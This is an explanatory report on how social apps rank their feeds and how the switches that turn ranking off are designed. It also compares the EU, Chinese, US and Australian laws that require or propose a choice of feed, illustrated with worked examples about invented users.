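# Algorithm-off switches and feed-choice mandates for social apps: how they are designed and whether they change use

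## What a ranked feed does and why lawmakers want an off switch

The feed is the stream of posts that a social app such as Instagram, TikTok or X shows when someone opens it. Most large apps show a ranked feed, in which software selects and orders posts by predicting how each user will respond to them. Many apps keep an older kind, the following feed, behind a tab or menu. It shows only posts from accounts the user follows, usually newest first. An algorithm-off switch replaces the ranked feed with a following feed or with one that does no profiling, which is the use of personal data, such as past viewing, to predict what a person will like.

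Some apps voluntarily offer a switch that turns off the ranked feed, and several governments want to require one. Australia plans to give every user the choice, and New York and California have passed laws that restrict ranked feeds for minors. Whether a switch changes anything depends first on what it removes, which in turn depends on how a ranked feed works.

### How an app builds a ranked feed

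X is the best-documented case because it published the working code and settings of its "For You" feed in August 2026. Users see this feed by default when they open the app, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts the user's reactions to each, adds the predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by score.

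According to the description that accompanies X's code (X, 2026), the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that a search model picks from the whole platform based on the user's past activity. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, reports that each request draws a few thousand candidates, of which 50 survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen.

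Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, linger on it, block its author or report it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most platforms base these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts, and judge similarity mainly by behaviour. He calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skipping half the videos, generates more than half a million records. The method works in aggregate, but its predictions for any single post are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

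The score is a weighted sum. For a user *u* and a post *i*,

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a \times P(a \mid u,i)$$

where *a* runs over the possible reactions, *P* is the predicted probability that this user will react in that way, and *w* is a weight the company sets. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a report in the Russian technology press, lists the August weights. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a link copied to send elsewhere 20, and a report to the moderators −234. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. It does not, since the weights multiply probabilities for one viewer and never touch the tally of likes or reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly register.

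The table compares three invented posts for an invented user, Ana: a three-hour-old photograph by an artist she follows, a ten-minute-old headline from a newspaper she follows, and a nine-hour-old jibe at cyclists from a stranger, the kind of post people find hard not to answer. The first four columns of numbers are Ana's predicted probabilities, and the last shows the result of applying X's August weights to them.

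| Post | Like (× 0.5) | Reply (× 5) | Repost (× 1) | Report (× −234) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Headline | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Jibe | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 0.041 |

The jibe's sum is 0.003 + 0.040 + 0.003 − 0.005, or about 0.041. X then multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, which lowers the jibe's score to 0.031. It still comes first, followed by the photograph and the headline. Ana is more than three times as likely to like the photograph as the jibe, but she is four times as likely to reply to the jibe, and a reply weighs ten times as much as a like. A chronological feed, which orders posts by time alone, would reverse the order, showing the headline first, then the photograph, then the jibe.

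Small changes to the weights can reorder the feed. If the artist followed Ana back, the code JOPR describes would raise the reply weight for the photograph from 5 to 20, which would lift its score to 0.050 and move it to the top. Companies do change their weights. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. It cut that to 1.5 times in 2020, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Twitter's 2023 documentation made a reply worth 27 reposts and a like worth half a repost, as interpreted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. By December the weight of a like had changed again, to 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running log of the code by the commentator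 Mick.

Narayanan argues that companies build feeds on reactions because their larger goals, such as revenue or users who keep coming back, can't guide the software when it has to choose one post for one person at one moment. Reactions arrive immediately and for every post, though engineers know they are only a stand-in for those goals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking system as the kind of weighted sum shown above, often with hundreds of further terms. Some of those terms score a post's quality regardless of who is viewing it, and some predict how a user would answer a survey question, such as whether the post was worth their time. A user who switches off the ranked feed may therefore lose some quality controls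 along with the engagement predictions.

### Three things people call "the algorithm"

Calls to turn off "the algorithm" conflate three practices that an app can combine or separate: recommending posts from strangers, reordering posts from accounts the user already follows, and using personal data, especially records of past behaviour, to do either.

Ana's three posts show how much these differ. Suppose the jibe has 40,000 likes across the country, the headline 300 and the photograph 12.

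| Feed | Strangers' posts | Order set by | Uses Ana's past behaviour | What Ana sees, from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Yes | Predicted reactions | Yes | Jibe, photograph, headline |
| Following feed, ranked | No | Predicted reactions | Yes | Photograph, headline |
| Following feed, newest first | No | Time | No | Headline, photograph |
| Non-profiled feed of popular posts | Yes | National popularity | No | Jibe, headline, photograph |

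People might call any of the lower three rows "algorithm off". The ranked following feed removes the stranger's jibe but still uses predictions. The popular-posts feed uses nothing about Ana's behaviour but keeps the jibe at the top. That last feed might satisfy a lawmaker who worries about surveillance, but it doesn't help one who worries about provocative material from strangers.

The boundaries between types of feed are also less clear than the table shows. Narayanan distinguishes a subscription model, in which posts reach only the author's followers, from a network model, in which followers can pass posts on. Twitter before 2016 was close to a pure network model, and that is usually what people have in mind when they ask for the chronological feed back. On such a feed, the jibe reaches Ana as soon as someone she follows reposts it. A following feed also depends on a kind of personal data,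 the list of accounts she follows, though she supplied that list on purpose. Ordering by time is itself a very simple algorithm, and it is biased towards whoever posted last.

### How ranking became the default

By 2010, Facebook was ranking posts with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank. It combined the user's closeness to the author, a weight for the type of post and the post's age, and the resulting feed was still roughly newest-first. Machine learning later replaced the hand-set parts. Twitter and Instagram both moved from chronological to ranked feeds in 2016. Instagram said users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, and it justified ranking as a way to choose the 30% they saw. ByteDance launched TikTok the same year and built it mainly around recommended posts, with a lesser role for posts from accounts the user followed. Other platforms have since come under pressure to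 do the same, and Reddit switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2021.

Besides the overload argument, companies have a commercial reason to rank feeds. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that users spend more time on an app and return to it more when posts are ranked by predicted engagement than when they appear in chronological order. This helps explain both why companies adopted ranking and why critics want it switched off.

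Chronological order later returned as an option. Twitter added a setting to show the latest tweets first. *What Recommendation Algorithms Do*, a chapter of the online textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*, uses that setting as its example of a simple recommendation algorithm. Instagram brought back a chronological choice in 2022, and X now has a "Following" feed alongside "For You". Much of what lawmakers ask for therefore already exists in some form on some apps. A feed-choice mandate (a legal duty to offer the switch, or to ask users which feed they want) matters mostly where it reaches apps that have no such option, makes the option easier to find, or changes which feed people get by default.

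### The reasoning behind the mandates

The public case for these laws is mostly about the time children spend on social apps and the harm it may do them. Iorio (2026) makes this case for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, in *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media. Regulate design*. Companies earn more when users stay longer, so they build feeds that profile each user and show whatever will keep that user on the app. A teenager who worries about body image lingers on posts that make the worry worse, and the feed shows more of them. In Iorio's account, the primary harm is compulsive use, where people regret the time they spend and cannot seem to stop, and this leads to depression, anxiety and self-harm. Another teenager might scroll just as compulsively through harmless memes, so Iorio would regulate the profiling and not the content. Iorio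 concludes that design rules should lead children to spend less time online.

Iorio's remedy is to prohibit profiling that aims to maximise children's time on an app. A switch is a weaker instrument, and for it to deliver the same benefit a longer series of things has to happen:

1. The platform offers the switch.
2. People use it.
3. They keep using it.
4. Their time on the app falls.
5. They do not simply move that time to another app.
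6. Their wellbeing improves.

Each link needs its own evidence, because showing that one holds doesn't show that the next does. The effect also shrinks at each link. In an invented example, 1,000 users get a switch, 50 try it, and 20 are still using it a month later. Those 20 each spend 15 fewer minutes a day on the app but 10 more on a rival app, a shift researchers call displacement. The net reduction is 100 minutes a day across all 1,000 users, or six seconds each. More favorable figures would give a larger reduction, but the example shows how leaving a feed could have a real effect on the people who do it, while a law that only offers the option has almost no effect on the population.

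Different kinds of study also cover different links in this chain, so one cannot substitute for another. An experiment that assigns people to a chronological feed and keeps them there starts at the fourth link. Figures on how many users use an off switch are evidence about the second link and perhaps the third, but not the later ones. A law that turns the ranked feed off by default for minors changes the early links, because nobody has to find a button. The question is then how many teenagers, or their parents, turn the ranked feed back on.

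Switching feeds might affect how people feel even if they scroll for just as long, because they would see different posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts at odds with the user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You" than posts in line with them. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, explains that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more. This makes an effect on how people feel plausible but doesn't establish it, because a mismatch with someone's values is not a measure of their mood or health. Any benefit would also depend on the replacement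 feed showing posts that are better for the user, which the popular-posts feed in Ana's example plainly does not.

### User control as an aim in itself

A second aim is to give people control over how an app selects what they read, including the right to refuse profiling, whether or not they end up calmer or spend less time on their phones. If someone switches to a following feed and then scrolls for longer because she finally sees her friends' posts, that is a failure under the wellbeing argument but a good outcome under this one. Under this aim, low use of the switch is a defect only if people cannot find the button. It might instead mean that most people are content with the ranked feed.

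Giving users control requires an alternative worth choosing. Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that calls for chronological feeds confuse recommendation in general with recommendation that maximises engagement. Large platforms have far more posts than anyone can read, so an unranked feed is a poor product there, and a choice between that and the engagement-ranked feed is a narrow one. Feeds can be ranked for other objectives. Epstein's team, for instance, has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user states, though Epstein concedes that it could echo personal taste.

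## How the switch is built: the replacement feed, the default and the button

What users get from an algorithm-off switch depends on what feed replaces the algorithmic one, which parts of the app change and for how long, what the default setting is, and whether a teenager or a parent controls the switch.

### What replaces the ranked feed

The most common replacement is a following feed. Instagram added one in March 2022, along with a narrower version called Favorites for accounts the user picks, according to Meta's *Two New Ways to Control Your Instagram Feed* (2022). Facebook added a similar tab, called Feeds, that July. Meanwhile, Meta, which owns both apps, was shifting their main feeds toward recommendations. In the Instagram announcement, it said it would add more recommendations over time, and Fortune (2022) reported that Facebook's main feed would become a place to discover posts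 from both followed and unfollowed accounts.

Switching to Instagram's Following view removes two systems. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, one system gathers posts from followed accounts, narrows them to about 700 with a lightweight model, then scores about 500 and puts them in order. The other suggests posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Ads can remain after this kind of switch. Meta describes Facebook's Feeds tab as showing the newest posts first, alongside ads.

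Some quality controls can also stay in place. Cunningham and colleagues note that when companies test "chronological" feeds on their own users, they typically keep some quality filters and rules for variety. But the test feeds at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter still showed a larger share of low-quality posts than the ranked feeds did. If lawmakers ban ranking strictly, a company can't move spam down the feed, but a loose ban would let it bring back much of the old ranking by calling it quality control.

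TikTok chose a different replacement feed for the European Union. When a user there turns personalisation off, the For You and LIVE feeds show videos popular locally and around the world, Mutisi (2023) reported in *TikTok users in Europe will be able to opt out*. The Following and Friends feeds remain but become chronological, according to Lindsey Gamble's *European TikTok Users Now Have Option to Opt Out of Personalized Content*.

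A feed of popular videos never runs out and works for someone who follows nobody, but it is generic. A teenager who uses TikTok to watch welding and Korean baking gets that week's most popular dance instead. Gamble suggests that such a feed might also leave less room for new creators. Popularity also depends on the ranked feed, because many of a video's views come from the ranked feed showing it to other people. A user who opts out therefore still sees the combined results of profiling everyone else.

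YouTube's nearest equivalent is an almost empty page. Since August 2023, people who turn off their watch history and have little earlier history stored have opened the app to a search bar and no recommended videos. Facebook has a weaker version. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* directs people who want non-personalised videos to the search box in the Feeds tab. Search works for people who know what they want, such as a video on fixing a bicycle, but it is much less useful to someone who just wants to fill ten minutes on a bus. YouTube users who want the empty page also have to give up the record of what they have watched.

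Other controls keep the ranked feed but let users adjust it. In June 2025 TikTok (2025) introduced Manage Topics, which lets users adjust how often they see videos on more than ten broad subjects, such as travel and sports. Users cannot use it to remove a subject entirely.

Meta's version, Your Algorithm, relies on language models. Recommendation software represents each post as a set of coordinates, with related posts close together, so a photograph of an actor's outfit sits near a video by the actor's stylist. Until recently the software had only numbers for these clusters. Language models can now describe a cluster in words such as "men's fashion", according to an explanation from Instagram that the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces. The app can then show users the topics it associates with them and let them add or delete topics. Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm'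 on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* that Meta launched this for Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026.

In October 2026 Meta began letting Facebook users type what they want more or less of, in plain language, into a chatbot prompt. The change applies to both the main feed and Reels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says recommendations adapt within the same session. A user could ask for recipes but no weight-loss advice, which they couldn't do by tapping "Not interested" on a cooking video.

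This gives users a better way to steer their feed, but it isn't an algorithm-off switch, since the software still profiles them and now has their typed requests as well. It is also unclear how much the requests count. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta did not disclose how Dear Algo, a similar feature in its text-based app Threads, weighs requests against other signals. If the tuning works, people will see more of what they like and could easily spend longer on the app.

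Bluesky, a network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone with the technical skill run a feed service. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky's servers request a list of post identifiers from the outside service, then fetch those posts and display them in the order given. The operator can use any rule, such as showing every post about astronomy, newest first, or only posts from friends who rarely write. This partly answers Narayanan's complaint that a choice between engagement ranking and no ranking is too narrow, and it lets researchers test a feed on real users. But people have to find a feed they like and trust whoever runs it, since that person can build profiles too. A feed that depends on a volunteer's server may also stop working if the volunteer loses interest.

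Most proposed switches are much simpler. Agata Stepnik, a communication researcher at the University of Sydney, objects that an all-or-nothing choice leaves out people who would like a few recommendations among posts from accounts they follow. Her comment appears in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, which includes Australian academics' reactions to their government's plan.

### How soon a following feed runs out

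Consider an invented teenager, Maya, who follows 150 accounts on a photo-sharing app and spends 20 minutes a day there. Suppose the accounts post at these rates:

| Accounts Maya follows | Number | Posts per account per day | Total posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and classmates | 110 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Creators, clubs and teams | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| News, meme and fan pages | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| All | 150 | | 100 |

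If Maya spends six seconds on each post, a day's posts last ten minutes, half her usual time. If she checks the app ten times a day, she finds about ten new posts on each visit and finishes them in a minute.

Most of those posts come from ten busy pages, which make up 7% of the accounts she follows but produce 80% of her feed. In a typical run of 20 posts, two come from friends. If the day's posts are spread evenly over 16 waking hours, a photograph that a friend posted eight hours ago has 50 newer posts above it, which take five minutes to scroll past, whereas a ranked feed could have put it at the top.

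If Maya mutes the busy pages, she has 20 posts a day, enough for two minutes. The app could instead show at most two posts a day from each account, which is one of the variety rules that companies can keep in a "chronological" feed. She would then have 40 posts, enough for four minutes, and more than a quarter of them would be from friends. The cap makes the feed shorter and more pleasant, but the company is again deciding which posts she sees.

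These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Someone who followed 600 accounts in the same proportions would have 40 minutes of posts a day and might never reach the end.

Suppose Maya follows the same 150 accounts on a short-video app and also spends 20 minutes a day there. Videos take more effort to make, so her friends might together post two a day, the creators and clubs nine, and the busy pages ten. At 20 seconds each, those 21 videos last seven minutes, slightly less than the photo feed. The two apps differ more in what she was watching before she switched feeds.

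On the photo app's ranked feed, Maya saw 200 posts in her 20 minutes. Suppose 80 came from accounts she follows. The switch removes the other 120 and adds 20 posts from followed accounts that the ranking system had left out. On the video app, she saw 60 videos. Suppose only three came from accounts she follows. The switch removes the other 57 and adds 18 videos from followed accounts that the ranking system had left out, presumably because it predicted that she would find strangers' videos more interesting.

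Maya might not follow as many as 150 accounts on a video app. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues explain in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that most social networks ask new users whom they want to follow, while TikTok starts by drawing inferences from behaviour such as how long they watch a video. A TikTok user can therefore have a good ranked feed and follow almost no one. If Maya followed 30 accounts in the same mix, she would get about four videos a day and finish them in under a minute and a half. A short-video company therefore has a good reason to offer popular videos as the replacement, and a law requiring a following feed would change TikTok far more than Facebook.

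Designers also choose what happens after the last post. The app can stop, which gives the user a natural point to put the phone down, or it can repeat older posts. If it shows recommendations instead, the ranked feed returns after ten minutes.

### What the main apps offer

Meta's *User Control* lists the newest-first feed and Your Algorithm together as ways to customise a feed, though only the first removes ranking. The table separates controls that remove ranking from those that don't. The dates show when each control appeared or when its owner announced it.

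| App | What can replace the ranked feed | What can tune it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | In the EU, popular local and worldwide videos | Topic settings, keyword filters, "Not interested", a refresh | Switch Aug 2023; topics June 2025 |
| YouTube | Home page with search and no recommendations, if watch history is off and little remains | "Not interested", deleting history | Empty home page Aug 2023 |
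| Instagram | Following and Favorites, newest first; Following also works in Reels | Your Algorithm, "Not interested", a reset | Following Mar 2022; reset in tests Nov 2024; Your Algorithm Dec 2025 |
| Facebook | Following and Favorites, newest first | Your Algorithm, "Show more" and "Show less" | Feeds tab July 2022; plain-language control Oct 2026 |
| X | "Following" tab beside "For You" | "Not interested", muted words | Tabs Jan 2023 |
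| Snapchat | In the EU, public video feeds without personalisation | Reporting and privacy settings | Switch Aug 2023 |

Whether users can turn off a ranked feed depends on where they live as well as which app they use. In August 2023 TikTok said it had no plans to offer its non-profiled feed to users outside the EU, who could use keyword filters and the "Not interested" button instead, according to Tubefilter (2023). The American Academy of Pediatrics' *What are some ways for youth to control what they see* describes Snapchat's controls as basic and suggests reporting posts and adjusting privacy settings, neither of which replaces a ranked feed.

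### Which parts of the app change, and for how long

Software chooses what comes next in several parts of a social app, and a switch may cover only one of them. Instagram has a Following view on its home screen, and Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes another inside Reels. The Explore page is harder to convert because it exists to show posts from strangers, so a following feed would leave little there. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* instead describes ways for users to tune the page, such as marking a post "Not interested". If Maya's switch covered only the home screen, she would reach the end of her feed after ten minutes, with Reels and Explore each one tap away.

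Autoplay and notifications need their own rules. A following feed changes which video comes next, but if autoplay is on, that video still starts without the viewer deciding to watch it. A notification about a stranger's popular post can also draw someone back into the recommendations they had turned off. A company can evidently make one control work across several parts of an app. TikTok's EU switch covers live video and search as well as the main feed, and Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) says that a few taps clear the recommended content in Explore, Reels and the main feed. After Instagram's reset, however, recommendations build up again.

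Many controls also expire. When Instagram's Following view was new, Popular Science's *The button that will put your Instagram feed in chronological order* warned that the choice would not last. In December 2026, Meta let some American teenagers make that view their default, but adults still could not, according to Bell (2026), *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*. Requests to Threads expire after three days, and "Show more" and "Show less" on Facebook change a post's score only temporarily.

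Whether a setting expires affects the user's effort more than the number of taps needed to set it. Instagram's Following view takes two taps, one on the logo and one on "Following". Refreshing TikTok's For You feed takes seven after opening the app, following the steps in Laptop Mag's *How to reset your For You feed on TikTok*. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day and has to choose Following each time will make 20 taps a day, or 7,300 a year. A lasting switch that took seven taps would require fewer taps in total by the fourth visit.

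Users also have to find the control. Jean Burgess, who studies digital media at Queensland University of Technology, says in the Scimex collection that platforms have often buried such options several layers deep in their settings. The number of taps makes no difference to people who don't know the option exists. Regulators and courts have examined controls that are hidden or that reset, and a home-screen button that keeps the user's choice would address both complaints.

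### The default, the prompt and the parent

An opt-out model gives people the ranked feed unless they decline it, while an opt-in model gives it only to people who agree to it. A third design makes everyone choose when they open the app, with neither option preselected. All three can use the same feeds and buttons, differing only in what happens to people who never touch the settings, who are often the majority.

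Raffaele Fabio Ciriello of the University of Sydney argues in the same collection for the opt-in model, saying that without it a switch moves responsibility for harm from the company to the individual. Amelie Burgess, a marketing researcher at Adelaide University, adds that the people most vulnerable to a harmful feed may be the least likely to notice the problem or change a setting. The objection to an opt-in default is that it makes the app worse for people who like their recommendations, at least until they agree to them. The worked example suggests that this loss would be greatest on short-video apps. Asking everyone to choose avoids favouring either feed in advance, but the result then depends heavily on how the question is asked.

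Companies can word that question to encourage either answer. "Do you want to keep seeing posts picked for you?" makes refusal sound like a loss, while "May we use your viewing history to choose what you see?" makes agreement sound like a concession, though both describe the same feed. Timing matters too, since someone who has just opened the app to answer a friend will probably tap whatever clears the screen. Lisa Harrison, a lecturer in communication at Flinders University, argues that the prompt's wording, timing and design will decide whether Australia's plan gives people a real choice. Harrison wants the law to specify all three and the country's online safety regulator to have the power to test them. Amanda Levido of Southern Cross University asks whether the prompt will appear only once. People can easily dismiss a single prompt by accident, but a company could use repeated prompts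 to wear down those who have already said no.

A switch for teenagers also needs a rule about who can change the setting. On Instagram's Teen Accounts, which have stricter settings built in, that depends on age. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of the built-in protections, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). If a following feed were one of those protections, a 15-year-old could not turn the ranked feed back on without a parent's permission.

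A parent's setting can also be much weaker than that. With the option Instagram introduced in December 2026, a supervising parent can make the following feed a teenager's default, but the teenager can still open the ranked one (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

Parental control works only in families where a parent has set up supervision and knows that the setting exists. A switch that teenagers control themselves reaches more households, and it suits a 17-year-old who wants fewer distractions during exams. It works poorly for the compulsive users many of these laws aim to protect, because they have to turn off the feed that keeps them scrolling. Neither arrangement helps a 14-year-old whose account lists an adult's date of birth.

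## Laws that give every user a choice of feed

A law that requires apps to offer the switch to everyone mostly avoids the problem of checking users' ages. The European Union and China have had such laws for several years, while the US Congress considered but did not pass one. In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed an online safety law that the government plans to use for the same purpose. These measures differ in which feeds count as an alternative and in whether an app must ask users to choose or can leave them to find the option.

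### The European Union's option without profiling

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act, a broad law on online services adopted in 2022, govern feeds. Article 27 covers all online platforms except those run by small firms. A platform that recommends content must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and why. X would have to tell Ana that predicted replies count heavily in her feed, but it probably wouldn't have to publish the exact weights.

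Where a platform offers more than one way of ordering posts, Article 27 also requires a control that lets users choose one and switch at any time. Users must be able to reach the control directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking happens, so a company can't put it several menus deep. Article 27 doesn't require a platform with only one feed to add another.

Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population), to provide at least one option "not based on profiling" for each of their recommender systems. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Because the requirement covers each recommender system, a following feed on Instagram's home screen would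 not be enough, and Reels and Explore would need an option too.

Article 38 restricts the data a system uses, not the way it sorts posts, so it doesn't require a chronological feed. A feed of locally popular videos, like the one TikTok built for Europe, can comply, and so could the popular-posts feed that puts the jibe at the top of Ana's screen. A feed that shows only posts from accounts Ana follows but ranks them by her predicted reactions wouldn't comply, because the predictions come from her past behaviour. Showing the same posts in chronological order should comply, because the app reads her list of accounts without inferring anything from it.

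Article 38 doesn't set a default either. A platform complies by making the option available, and it can show the ranked feed until the user asks for something else. In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, recommended a stricter rule that would have barred recommender systems from using profiling unless the user turned it on, but the final text left that out.

Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. It lists practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance, including giving one answer more prominence than another and using pop-ups to repeat a question the user has already answered. A large blue "Keep my feed" button above a small grey "Turn off" link would be an obvious candidate. The list doesn't mention choices that lapse whenever the app closes, so these are harder to judge,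 and European courts and regulators have had to work out how the general rules apply to them. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Europeans who look for a feed without profiling should therefore find one on any very large platform. But none of the three articles requires apps to ask users which feed they want, so people who have never heard of the option will keep the ranked feed.

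### China's rules and an American bill

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer either an option that doesn't draw on users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the company must stop recommending immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the labels that a service uses to target them. For example, a woman whom a shopping app has labelled an expectant mother could delete that label after a miscarriage and keep her other recommendations.

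The Chinese rules have no user threshold like Europe's 45 million, and they apply to search, shopping and delivery apps as well as social feeds. Like the European law, they let companies make the personalised version the default. The maximum fine for breaking Article 17 is 100,000 yuan (roughly US$14,000), which is very little for a large platform, but regulators can also order a service to suspend updates.

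In the United States, Senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have required large platforms to tell users when they used an "opaque algorithm" to choose content, and to let users switch to an "input-transparent" one through a prominent icon. A version passed the Senate in July 2024 as part of a larger bill on children's online safety, but the House did not pass it.

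The bill distinguished these by where the data came from. An input-transparent algorithm could use information that a user had expressly supplied for the purpose, such as search terms, saved preferences or followed accounts, but not a record of what the user had watched. If Ana typed "more painting, no arguments about cycling" into her app, a feed built only from that sentence would probably have qualified under the American bill. It is less clear whether the feed would comply with Article 38, because software that uses her words to predict what she will like may be profiling her. The American approach therefore leaves more room for the alternative Narayanan wants, a feed that is still ranked but serves goals the user has chosen.

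The table shows how each measure would apply to three possible replacement feeds, based on the wording of the laws and, for Australia, on what the government has announced.

| Measure | Followed accounts, newest first | Followed accounts, ranked by predicted reactions | Popular posts from strangers | Must the app ask users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted | No |
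| China, Article 17 | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted | No |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (not passed) | Accepted | Not accepted | Accepted | No, but it must notify them |
| Australia's plan | Accepted | Unclear | Not accepted | Yes |

### Australia's plan and the law behind it

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Communications Minister Anika Wells announced the Australian plan on 8 September 2026, in a statement titled *My feed, My Way*. Platforms would have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations, or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia has barred younger children from holding accounts on the largest platforms since December 2025. The maximum penalty for breaching the wider law is A$109.2 million, according to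 the announcement.

Albanese promised users a "genuine and enduring choice", according to Fortune's *Australia vows to hold big tech companies to account on social media* (2026). "Enduring" is aimed at controls that reset after each visit. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) suggests testing whether someone who chooses a feed of accounts they follow on Friday still gets that feed when they open the app on Saturday.

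The announcement specifies which accounts the posts come from but not the order in which they appear. The Nightly's *Social media laws* describes the alternative feed as chronological, but the government's wording would also fit a feed that ranks posts from followed accounts by the user's predicted reactions, which would still rely on profiling.

The draft bill that the government released the same day also left out the feed choice, as the law firm Mallesons noted in *Digital Duty of Care* (2026). The draft would create a "digital duty of care", which requires online services to take reasonable steps to keep users safe, and would let the communications minister require "user empowerment tools". These are controls over design features, which could include time limits or settings for the kind of content an app recommends. The minister would have to make a separate legal instrument to make the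 feed choice mandatory.

The minister would have to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and parliament could disallow the instrument. A company could challenge it in court only for legal error, not for being bad policy. Mallesons also found it unclear whether an app could comply by letting people adjust their recommendations instead of just turning them on or off. Meta's Your Algorithm would be useful evidence for a company arguing that it could.

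Wells was due to introduce the bill on 15 October (The Queenslander, *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers*, 2026), and it passed the lower house by 29 October (MacroBusiness, *Labor's internet censorship bill passes lower house*, 2026). The governing Labor party lacked a Senate majority, so it needed the Greens' support. The two parties reached a deal on 24 November, and parliament passed the bill the next day.

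The deal raised the maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care to the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above A$2.184 billion. Meta could be fined around A$10 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), though a court would decide the actual amount.

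Accounts of what Australia's new law requires differ. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that the law makes an option to turn off algorithms mandatory. GeekRadar reported that the vote only gave the minister the power to decide which services must offer the choice and how their controls should work, and that the communications department was consulting on those rules. GeekRadar is a small outlet, but its account is probably the more accurate one because it fits the structure that Mallesons found in the draft. Australia therefore probably does not have a feed-choice mandate yet.

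Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty of care starts 12 months after the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law. Wells announced the same transition period when the bill passed, so the duty is unlikely to apply before late 2027. Before then, the minister has to decide whether the choice of feed extends to separate video and search pages, how long it lasts, and what happens to people who ignore the notification.

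### The dispute over the default

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in September that the government avoided calling its plan either "opt-in" or "opt-out" and instead described a pop-up that offers both options. Some people will close the pop-up without choosing, so the app will still need a default feed.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the notification, and 500 choose to keep their recommendations, 100 choose the following feed and 400 dismiss the message. If the app treats dismissing the message as a choice to keep the ranked feed, 100 people switch to the following feed. If the app needs agreement before it can recommend anything, 500 people switch, at least at first. People who make an active choice get the same feed under either rule, so the dispute is about the 400 who dismissed the message.

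Wells has ruled out making opt-in the default, The Nightly reported. When a journalist asked about it shortly before the draft came out, she said she wanted to do "what is technically possible" and that people should choose their feeds themselves, according to a transcript published by the Minister for Communications. There is a sensible case for this position. Many people like their recommendations, and a direct question reaches users who would never explore the settings menu. It also means new users of a short-video app don't see an empty screen before they've followed anyone. But it leaves the ranked feed in place for anyone who doesn't pay attention to the question.

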